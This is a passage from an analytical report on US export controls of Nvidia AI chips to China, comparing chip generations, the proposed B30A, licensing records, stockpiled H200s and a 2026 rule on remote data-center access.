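This makes Rubin hard to compare with the H200, which Nvidia did not enter in 2026. Rubin would give about 3 to 4 times as many tokens per dollar as the H200 if the H200's software had improved as much as the GB300's, and 4.5 to 10 times as many if it had not improved at all.

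### Whether developers train in FP4

The 50 percent premium for training on H200s depends on American developers continuing to train in FP8. At its full FP4 speed, a B300 is three times as fast as in FP8, so matching it with H200s would cost 4.4 times as much as using B300s, instead of 1.45 times.

The difficulty with FP4 is rounding, because apart from its sign, an FP4 number can take only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale so that these values cover that group's range. According to IFP, OpenAI had used FP4 for part of its GPT-OSS model by December 2025, but combined it with longer formats, so the chips had to do the arithmetic at FP8 speed.

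Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, from June 2026, says that the company has since used NVFP4 to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights. DeepSeek built FP4 into the design of its V4 model, according to Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, but storing weights in FP4 does not require FP4 arithmetic. Nemotron is therefore the clearest case of large-scale FP4 training, and Nvidia, which developed it, also sells the chips.

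The gain is also smaller than the peak speeds imply. In an MLPerf training test, 512 Blackwell Ultra chips (the B300 family) used NVFP4 to train a model with 405 billion weights to the required quality in 64.6 minutes. Nvidia reports that this was 1.9 times as fast as its earlier FP8 entry, compared with a threefold difference in peak speed. Some of the work probably still ran in longer formats, and chips spend time waiting for data. With a gain of 1.9, the H200 cluster would cost about 2.8 times as much as the B300 cluster (1.45 × 1.9).

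For a developer that has switched to FP4, 2.8 is a better estimate than 1.45 or 4.4. Many developers have probably not switched yet. IFP cites an Epoch AI finding that earlier number formats took three to four years to spread widely, which would put widespread use of FP4 at about 2028 or 2029. It also notes that Google and Anthropic train on non-Nvidia chips, which did not support 4-bit training when IFP wrote.

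For running models, however, the top AI labs were all using FP4 by February 2026, according to Patel and colleagues. IFP's deduction of a factor of 2 for the number format is therefore out of date, at least for the part of that work limited by arithmetic speed.

### Whether buyers can simply use more chips

Matching the FP8 performance of 100,000 B300s takes 225,000 H200s, which need more space and electricity. At maximum power, the H200 servers draw 287 megawatts and the B300 servers draw 189, not counting cooling. Energy is a small part of the cost, so the extra electricity matters little as long as the site can get it.

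A company with a fixed power supply has a bigger problem. Its 287 megawatts would run 152,000 B300s, giving it 50% more computing power. The difference can be far greater for running models. Nvidia claims that a GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as an H200 server on DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput*. Limited power probably matters less in China than in the United States, because China has several times the generating capacity, as IFP notes, though a particular site can still run short.

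The supply of chips is a tighter limit. A B300 has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while the 2.25 H200s that replace it need 13.5. Both chips use the same type of memory, so when it is scarce, Nvidia gets less computing power from it by making H200s than by making B300s. A Chinese buyer also needs export licenses for every additional chip.

A two-generation gap is much harder to make up by adding chips. Matching 100,000 Rubin chips in FP8 takes about 884,000 H200s, almost four times as many chips as Colossus held in June 2025. The H200 servers alone would draw 1,100 megawatts. Experts told IFP that communication between chips may start to slow training in clusters of well over 100,000 chips. The cost formula leaves out this slowdown, so it probably understates the cost of matching the largest Rubin clusters.

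### When large linked racks matter

Most leading developers now use "mixture-of-experts" models, which divide most of their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and sends each token to eight of them. Each chip in an eight-chip server must hold 32 experts per layer, but if the experts are spread over 64 chips, each chip holds only four. That leaves more memory for users' conversations and lets each chip serve more users every time it reads the weights.

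The chips then have to exchange data at each of these layers. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink inside a Blackwell rack, but usually only 50 to 100 between servers. Eight-chip servers can spread a model in the same way, but they lose time exchanging data over the slower links.

The rack's advantage depends on the speed each user wants. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, a GB200 in a rack produced almost three times the output of a B200 in an eight-chip server. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage nearly vanished because each machine was serving so few users that the model's work fit in one server. The two machines use the same Blackwell die, so the difference comes mainly from how Nvidia connects the chips.

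The results are similarly uneven for newer models. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200 servers costs 1.9 times as much as on a GB300 rack at a middle speed, but only 1.1 times as much at a lower speed and a higher one. When SemiAnalysis replayed the work of coding agents, the B200 servers cost seven times as much as the rack at one speed and slightly less at two others.

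IFP's experts saw little need for large racks in training. For running large models at middling speeds, though, the lack of a rack may be a bigger disadvantage for H200 users than the chip's slower arithmetic, since the H200 did much worse against racks than against eight-chip servers. A Blackwell chip approved for China would therefore be worth considerably more if Nvidia could sell it in 72-chip racks.

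### How long a generation stays in use

IFP estimates that developers train leading models on a chip generation for about four years, which fits the clusters in use at the end of 2025. Hopper was then three years old, and 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters, including the top seven, used mainly Hopper chips. Blackwell had been shipping for about a year, but IFP knew of no published model trained on it. Building a large cluster and training a model on it takes time, so a generation's first leading models appear well after its chips do.

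IFP expected future chip generations to have shorter lives because it assumed a new one would arrive every year. The slower pace of about one every two years weakens that argument. Rapid growth in the largest training runs could still shorten a generation's life, since each run needs more chips than the last.

Four years is also an average for companies that mostly bought their chips new. Once a company owns a chip, it pays only to run it. An H200 server uses about 1.5 times as much electricity as a B300 server for the same FP8 work, which is rarely enough reason to throw the H200 server away. A company deciding what to buy in December 2026 also has to count the purchase price, and it would pay about three times as much for the same FP8 training on H200s as on Rubin.

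American companies can avoid that cost by buying Rubin. A Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips legally can't get Rubin, so it may keep buying and using Hopper chips long after American developers have stopped training their leading models on them. If it received H200s at the end of 2026 and used them for four years, it would still be running them in late 2030, about two years after Nvidia plans to release Feynman.

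## The cut-down Blackwell chip reportedly designed for China

In 2025, Nvidia was preparing a chip for China based on Blackwell, then its newest generation. The chip, tentatively named the B30A, was reportedly half of a B300. In November 2025, the US government refused to allow its sale. Nvidia has never published the chip's specifications, so almost everything written about it relies on anonymous sources or on estimates based on them.

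### Who has said what about the B30A

Nvidia has confirmed only that it wanted to sell China a new data-center chip. On August 22, 2025, a reporter in Taiwan asked Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, about a possible B30A. Huang replied that he was offering China "the follow-on to H20", according to Kurtenbach (2025), in *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’*. He said the decision belonged to the US government and it was too soon to know the outcome, but he did not describe the design. In a statement printed by Windows Central, Nvidia said only, "We evaluate a variety of products for our roadmap." Huang had also said that Nvidia could not cut Hopper down any further, so the next chip for China would have to be a Blackwell, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Could Receive Approval for Blackwell AI Chip in China*.

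Anonymous sources described the chip, called the B30A, to Reuters in August 2025. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of the report, it would have one processor die instead of the B300's two, and about half the B300's computing power. It would keep high-bandwidth memory and NVLink. Nvidia expected to give Chinese customers samples within a month, and wider sales could slip into 2026, according to Jon Peddie Research.

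In its report on Blackwell sales, IFP assumed that a chip with half the dies would also have half the memory (four stacks of HBM instead of eight) and half the performance in every respect. It warned that the real chip might differ in name, design or speed, and said another possible design was a B200 or B300 with some cores disabled.

A chip with disabled cores would use as much silicon as a full B200 or B300, so Nvidia would have had little reason to charge less than half their price. The single-die version fits the reported price better.

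### The B30A compared with the H20, H200 and B300

The B30A column below halves the B300's figures, except for the price. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second. IFP collected the prices from press reports in 2025.

| | H20 | H200 | B30A (estimated) | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Speed in FP8 | 296 | 1,979 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
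| Memory bandwidth, GB per second | 4,000 | 4,800 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Price per chip | $10,000–13,000 | $40,000–55,000 | $22,500 | $53,000 |
| FP8 speed per $1,000 | 23–30 | 36–49 | 111 | 94 |

The B30A's TPP would be 30,000, about 12.7 times that of the H20 (2,368), which was the best Nvidia chip China could legally buy when IFP wrote. It would also be 18.75 times the export threshold of 1,600, which IFP used because it applies to chips with a high performance density.

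These ratios are somewhat inflated, because the B300 gets its TPP from its extra speed in FP4. In FP8, the B30A would be 8.4 times as fast as the H20 but only 1.26 times as fast as the H200. Its memory bandwidth would be the same as the H20's and a sixth lower than the H200's. A developer training in FP8 would get a modest improvement over the H200, while one running a finished model for a few users at a time might prefer the H200 for its higher bandwidth.

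The price comparison with the H200 is less certain than the table suggests. IFP's H200 prices date from May 2025 and make the chip look very expensive. Based on the rental prices in IFP's later report on Hopper chips, an H200 server costs 55 percent as much as a B300 server, the same share IFP estimates for a B30A server. On that basis, the B30A would do only about 13 to 26 percent more FP8 work than the H200 for the same money, depending on which version of the B300 Nvidia halved.

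By the measures used earlier for the lag, the B30A would have been a large step for China. In the autumn of 2025, it would have been in the same generation as the frontier chip, which had twice its TPP and memory bandwidth. The H20 was a generation behind, and the frontier chip had 25 times its TPP.

### Why halving a two-die chip removes little of its value

Nvidia makes a B300 by joining two dies, each with its own four stacks of memory, in one package to work as a single chip. The B30A would be one of these halves. Its parts would run as fast as those in a B300, with the same ratio of computing power to memory. IFP therefore saw little reason to expect a cluster of B30As to achieve a smaller share of its peak speed than a cluster of B300s.

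Two B30As would contain the same dies and memory as one B300 and cost $8,000 less, at $45,000 for the pair. But the two chips would have to exchange data over NVLink instead of inside the package, and the buyer would need twice as many network connections. This is why IFP put the cost of a matching cluster at 1.24 times that of a B300 cluster.

Performance density, the 2023 measure aimed at small chips, does not change at all when Nvidia halves the chip. If each Blackwell die is about as large as Hopper's 814 square millimeters, the figures are:

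- B300: 60,000 / 1,628 = 37
- B30A: 30,000 / 814 = 37

Both are more than six times the strictest density threshold of 5.92.

Disabling part of a die, as Nvidia did for the H20, removes far more value. Nvidia still has to manufacture the whole die, so the price falls by less than the speed. Matching the arithmetic speed of one H200 takes 6.7 H20s, which cost $67,000 to $87,000 at IFP's prices, compared with $40,000 to $55,000 for the H200. The buyer also has to connect 6.7 times as many chips. Together, the H20s would have far more memory bandwidth than the H200, but that helps little in training.

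Cutting the memory instead would mainly slow the running of finished models. A government can therefore limit one kind of work by having Nvidia disable the relevant part of the chip. Halving the whole chip doesn't target any particular kind of work, and the buyer can make up for it by ordering twice as many.

The B30A would have far exceeded the limits for unlicensed sales, so Nvidia could sell it only if the government agreed. The 2023 thresholds limited a chip with one Blackwell die to about 8 percent of that die's TPP (2,400 / 30,000). The B30A would also have matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which had been enough to require a license since April 2025.

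This design carried little risk for Nvidia if the government refused to allow its sale to China. IFP pointed out that the company would not need to change its existing designs much and could use the same dies for B300s instead.

### Blackwell cards that need no license

Nvidia also made weaker Blackwell products that do comply with the limits. One is the RTX6000D, which Reuters' sources mentioned alongside the B30A and which IFP calls the RTX Pro 6000D. It sold poorly in 2025. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies hoped Washington would soon allow something more powerful. Chinese regulators also barred companies from buying the card and the H20, in what IFP described as a push for domestic chips.

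A similar card, the RTX Pro 5500, has done much better. Nvidia released it in September 2026 for professional workstations. It has 84 gigabytes of GDDR7, a type of graphics-card memory, instead of HBM. Its bandwidth is 1,398 gigabytes per second, according to 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026). That is about a third of the B30A's estimated bandwidth, and Nvidia presumably kept it low because of the April 2025 license requirement.

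In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the RTX Pro 5500 needs 70 / 1,398 = 0.05 seconds to read the weights. A single user therefore gets at most 20 tokens per second, compared with at most 57 on an H20 or a B30A. The RTX Pro 5500 is cheaper, at about $11,400, but the B30A would still offer about 45 percent more memory bandwidth per dollar.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's biggest internet companies, have nevertheless ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, mainly to run finished models, according to the Reuters report that Stan summarized. The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026) reports that Weimob, a smaller company that provides commerce and marketing services, plans a cluster of about 5,000.

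Nvidia has told customers to expect commercial deliveries of these cards from the first quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a Bloomberg report that orders had reached $70 billion by November 2026 and that Nvidia would deliver only about 1 percent of the cards over the next few months.

China can therefore legally buy Blackwell technology, but only in products that Nvidia did not build for large data centers. The term "exportable chip" covers only data-center chips, so it still refers to the H200.

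### From Trump's offer to the November 2025 refusal

President Trump suggested a weaker Blackwell before Reuters reported on the B30A. On August 11, 2025, he ruled out a deal on the full chip, which he claimed no other country would have for five years. But IFP quoted him as saying he might agree to a "somewhat enhanced — in a negative way — Blackwell" and would "take 30% to 50% off of it". Taking 30 percent off a B300 leaves a TPP of 42,000 and taking off 50 percent leaves 30,000, which puts the reported B30A at the weaker end of the range he described.

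In late October, Trump expected to discuss Blackwell with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at their meeting in South Korea, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Wccftech. After the meeting on October 30, Trump told reporters, "We did discuss chips," but said that he and Xi had not talked about approving Blackwell sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025). The next day, Huang said he had no current plans to sell Blackwell chips in China but added, "I hope so someday," Fortune (2025) reported.

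In November, the United States blocked the B30A, according to The Decoder. Zuhair's *President Trump Calls Himself a “Referee” in NVIDIA–China Hostilities* instead cites a CNBC correspondent's claim that the deadlock came from Beijing, not the Trump administration. Beijing had told Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia hardware, but The Decoder reported that people familiar with the matter thought it might make an exception for the B30A because the chip would speed up training. Beijing never had to decide because the US did not allow the sales.

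About a month later, on December 8, Trump approved the H200, which is from an older generation than the B30A his administration had refused. The B30A had almost twice the H200's TPP, but the H200 is nearly as good for much of the same work. It has 79 percent of the B30A's estimated FP8 speed and 20 percent more memory bandwidth.

The B30A would still have had two advantages, FP4 and the 72-chip rack. With the 1.9-fold gain that Nvidia got from FP4 in training, a B30A would train about 2.4 times as fast as an H200 (1.26 × 1.9). The rack makes large models much cheaper to run at some speeds, and IFP thought Nvidia would probably sell the B30A both in eight-chip servers and in racks of 72.

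### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

Trump and Xi kept talking about AI in 2026, but nothing suggests that they revived the B30A. Their May talks in Beijing produced no signed agreement on AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. They held another summit in Shenzhen in November. Trump later said he had mentioned to Xi that Huang had resigned from Nvidia, as reported by Diniar (2026), in *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok*. Huang had stepped down as chief executive on November 12, and Nvidia's board brought him back on November 23.

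While in Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in "two years or three years", because by then the company would have something better. *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) notes that his term ends in January 2029, so the decision could fall to the next president.

On November 29, when a reporter asked whether China should have access to Blackwell, Trump answered, "No, they shouldn't have. No, not to Blackwell," according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026). He also said that Huang had two new chips coming that would make Blackwell obsolete. His answer is consistent with his remarks in Shenzhen, where he had offered Blackwell only for a later date.

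Neither remark mentioned a cut-down version. If a president eventually allows the full Blackwell chips, Nvidia will not need a half-size one. The January 2026 rule that made H200 licenses possible has not led to approval of the B30A. Nvidia does not appear to have renamed the chip or formally abandoned it. Its Blackwell sales in China now depend on the RTX Pro 5500.

The B30A would also be a weaker offer today than in 2025. It would be one generation behind Rubin, the frontier chip, with about a fifth of Rubin's TPP and memory bandwidth.

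### The case for selling the B30A

Nvidia's main argument is that Chinese programmers who keep working with its hardware and software are less likely to move to competitors such as Huawei, according to Jon Peddie Research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar case in July 2025, telling CNBC that the American strategy was to keep China reliant on American chip technology. Nvidia also had a lot of money at stake. China provided 13 percent of its revenue in the fiscal year before the B30A reports, and Huang estimated that the Chinese market for AI chips could reach $50 billion by 2026, according to The Decoder.

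Lutnick's defense of the H20 does not easily apply to the B30A. He had assured viewers that China would not get even the third-best American chip, but by TPP the B30A would have been the third-best of Nvidia's main data-center chips, behind the B300 and the B200. It would have ranked fourth only by memory bandwidth, where the H200 is also ahead of it.

Supporters of sales also argue that every Nvidia chip sold in China takes a customer from Huawei and slows the growth of China's own chip industry. IFP replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to serve those customers. It estimated that China's production of high-bandwidth memory in 2026 would be enough for only 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, equal in processing power to 55,000 B300s. IFP also argued that Beijing could always reserve customers for Huawei, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure, as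 it did with the American memory maker Micron in 2023.

The events of 2026 mostly support these replies. Chinese companies probably would not have ordered millions of workstation cards if Huawei and other domestic suppliers could have met their needs. Beijing also restricted H200 imports, which shows it is willing to protect the domestic market even when computing power is scarce.

IFP had expected Beijing's restrictions to be brief or to become narrower, but they were still holding back H200 sales in November 2026. If Beijing had similarly restricted the B30A, Nvidia would have earned much less from it than supporters of the sale hoped, and China would have gained much less computing power than opponents feared.

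A possible exception for training would have weakened the supporters' argument. Officials at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology believe that domestic chips can replace Nvidia's for running finished models, according to The Decoder. If Beijing had let in B30As mainly for training, Huawei could have kept much of its market while Chinese developers got American chips for the work where domestic chips were the weakest substitute.

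### The case against, and the replies to it

IFP mainly objected that the B30A would let Chinese companies build clusters as powerful as American ones for about 20 percent more money, an extra cost the Chinese state could easily subsidize. IFP calculated that large sales would greatly reduce the American lead in total computing power.

Export licenses can limit the number of chips sold. In October 2025, a White House adviser said the administration would approve only less advanced chips, such as the H20, and only in quantities that preserved the American lead. IFP answered that even limited sales of the B30A would go against this policy, because its price-performance was as good as that of any chip Nvidia sold.

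A strict limit would reduce the harm that IFP described, since a few thousand chips would not change the balance between the two countries. It would also weaken the reason for selling them, which is to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's platform, because most of those developers would still have to use other chips.

Opponents also worry about supply. Two B30As would use the same dies and memory as one B300, so if factories are already at full capacity, Nvidia can serve Chinese customers only by making fewer chips for everyone else. This objection is much weaker if manufacturers can expand production, and IFP considered both possibilities. Supply seems tight at present. Stan reported that two of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to use much of its production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, for Rubin from 2027. That was one reason to doubt that Nvidia could fill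 the Chinese orders for workstation cards.

Supporters can answer that Huawei already sells powerful systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and may have more total processing power than a B30A server. IFP called this comparison misleading because buyers can connect as many servers as they like. It argued that the cost per unit of performance and the number of chips available matter instead. It estimated that each B30A would have 2.2 times the processing power of a 910C, 25 percent more memory bandwidth and 2.9 times the performance per dollar.

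The House Select Committee on the CCP objected that the H20 outperformed Chinese chips. By these figures, that objection would apply much better to the B30A, which would have been ahead of them in both arithmetic and memory bandwidth.

Members of Congress have since tried to make some of these decisions themselves instead of leaving them to the president. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill to restrict AI chip exports, had reached the negotiations over the annual defense package by November 19, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026). Ten days later, Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026) reported that lawmakers were trying to quickly pass a bill that would ban all Nvidia chip shipments to China for 18 months. Such a ban would block the B30A and end licensed sales of the H200.

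## Which chips Chinese companies actually use

The lag described so far is the gap between the frontier chip and the best chip that American rules allow into China. Chinese companies may use worse chips than the rules allow, if approved chips never arrive, or better ones, if they rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones. The "lag in use" is the gap between the frontier chip and the best chips that Chinese companies actually use, wherever those chips are.

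In 2026, Chinese companies received only a small share of the H200s that Washington had licensed for China, but they had access outside the country to Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never had permission to ship to them in China.

### Licenses for 580,000 Nvidia chips

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published confidential export license records. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips made by Nvidia and its American rival AMD, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licenses, approved more than 879,000 of those chips. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000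 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

The Washington Post counted almost 580,000 Nvidia chips among those approved, according to Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). That leaves about 300,000 for AMD. The Nvidia chips were presumably mostly H200s, since Trump had approved that chip at the start of the period. Measured by TPP, 580,000 H200s equal about 153,000 B300s (580,000 × 15,832 / 60,000).

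Across both manufacturers, BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Together they account for less than a third of the total.

A licensed sale may never happen. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the records mark their entries "Approved, not shipped." On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee that "very few shipments" of H200s and equivalent chips had taken place. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he called the quantity "trivial."

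For seven months, Trump's approval of the H200 changed the lag of the chips Chinese companies could legally buy, but hardly affected the lag of the chips they used. They could still use the H800s they had bought in 2023, which match the H200's arithmetic speed but have slower memory and slower links to other chips. They needed more chips that fast, but the H20, the main chip they bought legally after 2023, is much slower.

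### Beijing's import permits and the chips in Hong Kong

Much of the delay came from Beijing. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running finished models. Reuters repeated these details in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

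ByteDance and Tencent received Nvidia H200 chips in August under import licenses that Beijing grants case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Beijing required each company to keep most of its US-approved allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months. Ten thousand is a twentieth of the number of Hopper chips in xAI's Colossus cluster in June 2025, which was 200,000.

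American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips there already count as exported. Their owners presumably need only Beijing's permission to move them into mainland data centers.

Nvidia's accounts give another way to estimate deliveries. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. That would be 44,000 to 60,000 H200s at IFP's 2025 prices of $40,000 to $55,000 per chip, or 82,000 at about $29,000, the price that rental rates imply.

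| | H200s | B300s with the same total TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips licensed by BIS, December 2025 to May 2026 | almost 580,000 | 153,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 | 158,000 |
| Possible total of Beijing's import permits | under 200,000 | under 53,000 |
| Estimated from Nvidia's sales, August to October 2026 | 44,000–82,000 | 12,000–22,000 |
| Received by each of several large companies | about 10,000 | 2,600 |

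The sales figure is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 chips each, but it is hard to reconcile with the stockpile. Even at $29,000 apiece, 600,000 H200s would cost more than $17 billion, about seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Earlier sales are unlikely to make up the difference, given what Kessler told Congress in July. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or Reuters' sources may have overestimated their number.

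The stockpile is also slightly larger than the number of Nvidia chips that BIS had licensed by May. If both figures are right, BIS must have approved more chips since then, which is plausible. According to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), The Information reported in November that Kessler had been pressing his staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster, sometimes over other departments' objections.

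### Nvidia's halt in November 2026

According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, Kress announced on November 17 that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, but she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's sales forecast included no further shipments.

One possible reason is that Nvidia would gain little by sending more H200s to Hong Kong while Beijing was holding back most of the stockpile already there. Another is pressure from Congress, where several committees were examining Nvidia's business in China that month.

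Beijing could reduce the halt's short-term effect by letting in the existing stockpile. Chinese companies would then gain the processing power of about 158,000 B300s without Nvidia shipping another chip. If Beijing keeps to a total of 200,000 chips, they would gain about a third of that.

### Blackwell chips in other countries

Until November 2026, American rules restricted selling chips to Chinese companies much more tightly than renting them computing power. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to a law firm's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent Blackwell chips in a foreign data center, even though Nvidia could not ship the same chips to China.

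Some Chinese companies may also have bought Blackwell chips for use abroad. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026, Trump administration officials feared Chinese companies had legally acquired Blackwell servers through foreign subsidiaries. Companies such as Alibaba could buy these servers in most countries outside China because the United States had not consistently applied its restrictions to a buyer's parent company. The loophole dated from May 2025, when the administration changed its export rules, and by June 2026 officials had written new guidance to close it.

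The November rule also suggests that some data centers already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, because it sets a deadline for them. The rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

This is better evidence that Chinese companies had access to Blackwell chips than that they trained particular models on them. Training is still a likely use. Foreign sites suit training better than they suit services that have to answer users quickly, because training doesn't need to be near a company's customers. Chinese developers also had the most to gain from foreign chips in training, where domestic chips are a weaker substitute.

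How far a company's hardware trails the frontier depends heavily on which of these chips it has. The table compares them with Rubin, the frontier chip in December 2026.

| Chip | How a Chinese company could have it | Generations behind | TPP ratio | Memory bandwidth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | through a data center abroad | 1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| H200 | with permission from both governments | 2 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
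| H800 | bought in 2023 | 2 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| H20 | bought since 2024 | 2 | 59 | 4.8 |

Before Nvidia began shipping Rubin in August 2026, a Chinese company using B300s abroad had no generational lag. The lag in use describes only a company's best chips, so a company that rented a few hundred B300s could close the generational gap but still be far behind in total computing power and unable to train a leading model.

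### Smuggled chips and their prices

Chinese companies have also obtained barred chips inside China. Three people told Reuters small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to AsiaOne. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said Nvidia's license applications relied on some companies that were possible fronts for smuggling. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips.

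There are no published sales figures for smuggled chips, but prices on the unofficial market give some indication of supply. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. For servers with Blackwell chips, which remain barred, sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million).

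The earlier H200 price, about 2 million yuan, dates from before the United States allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025, so an unofficial market for the chip must already have existed. Chinese buyers were apparently paying little extra at the time, since IFP's figures imply a price of roughly $290,000 for an ordinary H200 server, which is close to what they paid.

By October 2026 they were paying about three times that estimate, and more than five times IFP's $530,000 estimate for a B300 server. Higher prices elsewhere may explain part of the increase, but a premium this large suggests that smugglers were bringing in far fewer chips than buyers wanted. It does not show how many they brought in, because strong enough demand could keep prices high even with tens of thousands of smuggled chips.

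For most training, the H200 was still the better buy. If the Blackwell servers had eight B300s each, they cost 3.3 times as much as the H200 servers but were only 2.25 times as fast in FP8, so the same FP8 work cost almost 50 percent more. A developer that got the 1.9-fold gain Nvidia reports for FP4 training would instead save about a fifth with Blackwell. The Blackwell price may reflect demand for FP4, or for running large models, where Blackwell's advantage is often greater.

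### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule to stop Chinese companies from avoiding American chip restrictions by using data centers in other countries. The rule took effect on November 19. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

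The rule requires a license for supplying the chips, not for renting out their computing power. A supplier needs the license before sending advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China. The same restriction applies to companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo.

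"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the chips added together. For a data center with one type of chip, the limit is:

- H200: 12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758 chips
- B300: 12,000,000 / 60,000 = 200 chips
- Rubin: 12,000,000 / 140,000 = 86 chips

Two 72-chip racks of B300s stay below the limit, but three exceed it. The limit is small for training, since the 200,000 Hopper chips in Colossus had about 264 times as much computing power. But 200 B300s are enough to run large models for customers or adapt a finished model to a new task.

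Companies cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among sites that work together. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies a single limit to "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. Sites without such links appear to have separate limits. That leaves some room for running finished models, which a company can do independently at each site, but much less for training, in which the chips constantly exchange results.

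The rule also applies if a data center changes customers later. An operator that imported B300s for a local company and then switched them to a Chinese company would need a license once it passed the limit. The rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, which could be important for companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. The rule treats these countries as having a higher risk of diversion, in which chips reach buyers who are not supposed to have them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if the exporter reports the shipments, as Stan and Morrison Foerster describe.

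Data centers that exceeded the limit before the rule took effect have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions."

### How enforcement would change the lag in use

If BIS enforced the rule strictly and granted few licenses, Chinese companies would lose most of their legal access to Blackwell outside China. A company that was training on B300s abroad would have to use Hopper chips at home. Its lag would grow from one generation to two, and its TPP ratio from 2.3 to 8.8. This could happen within a few months, whereas the legal lag grows only when Nvidia ships a better chip.

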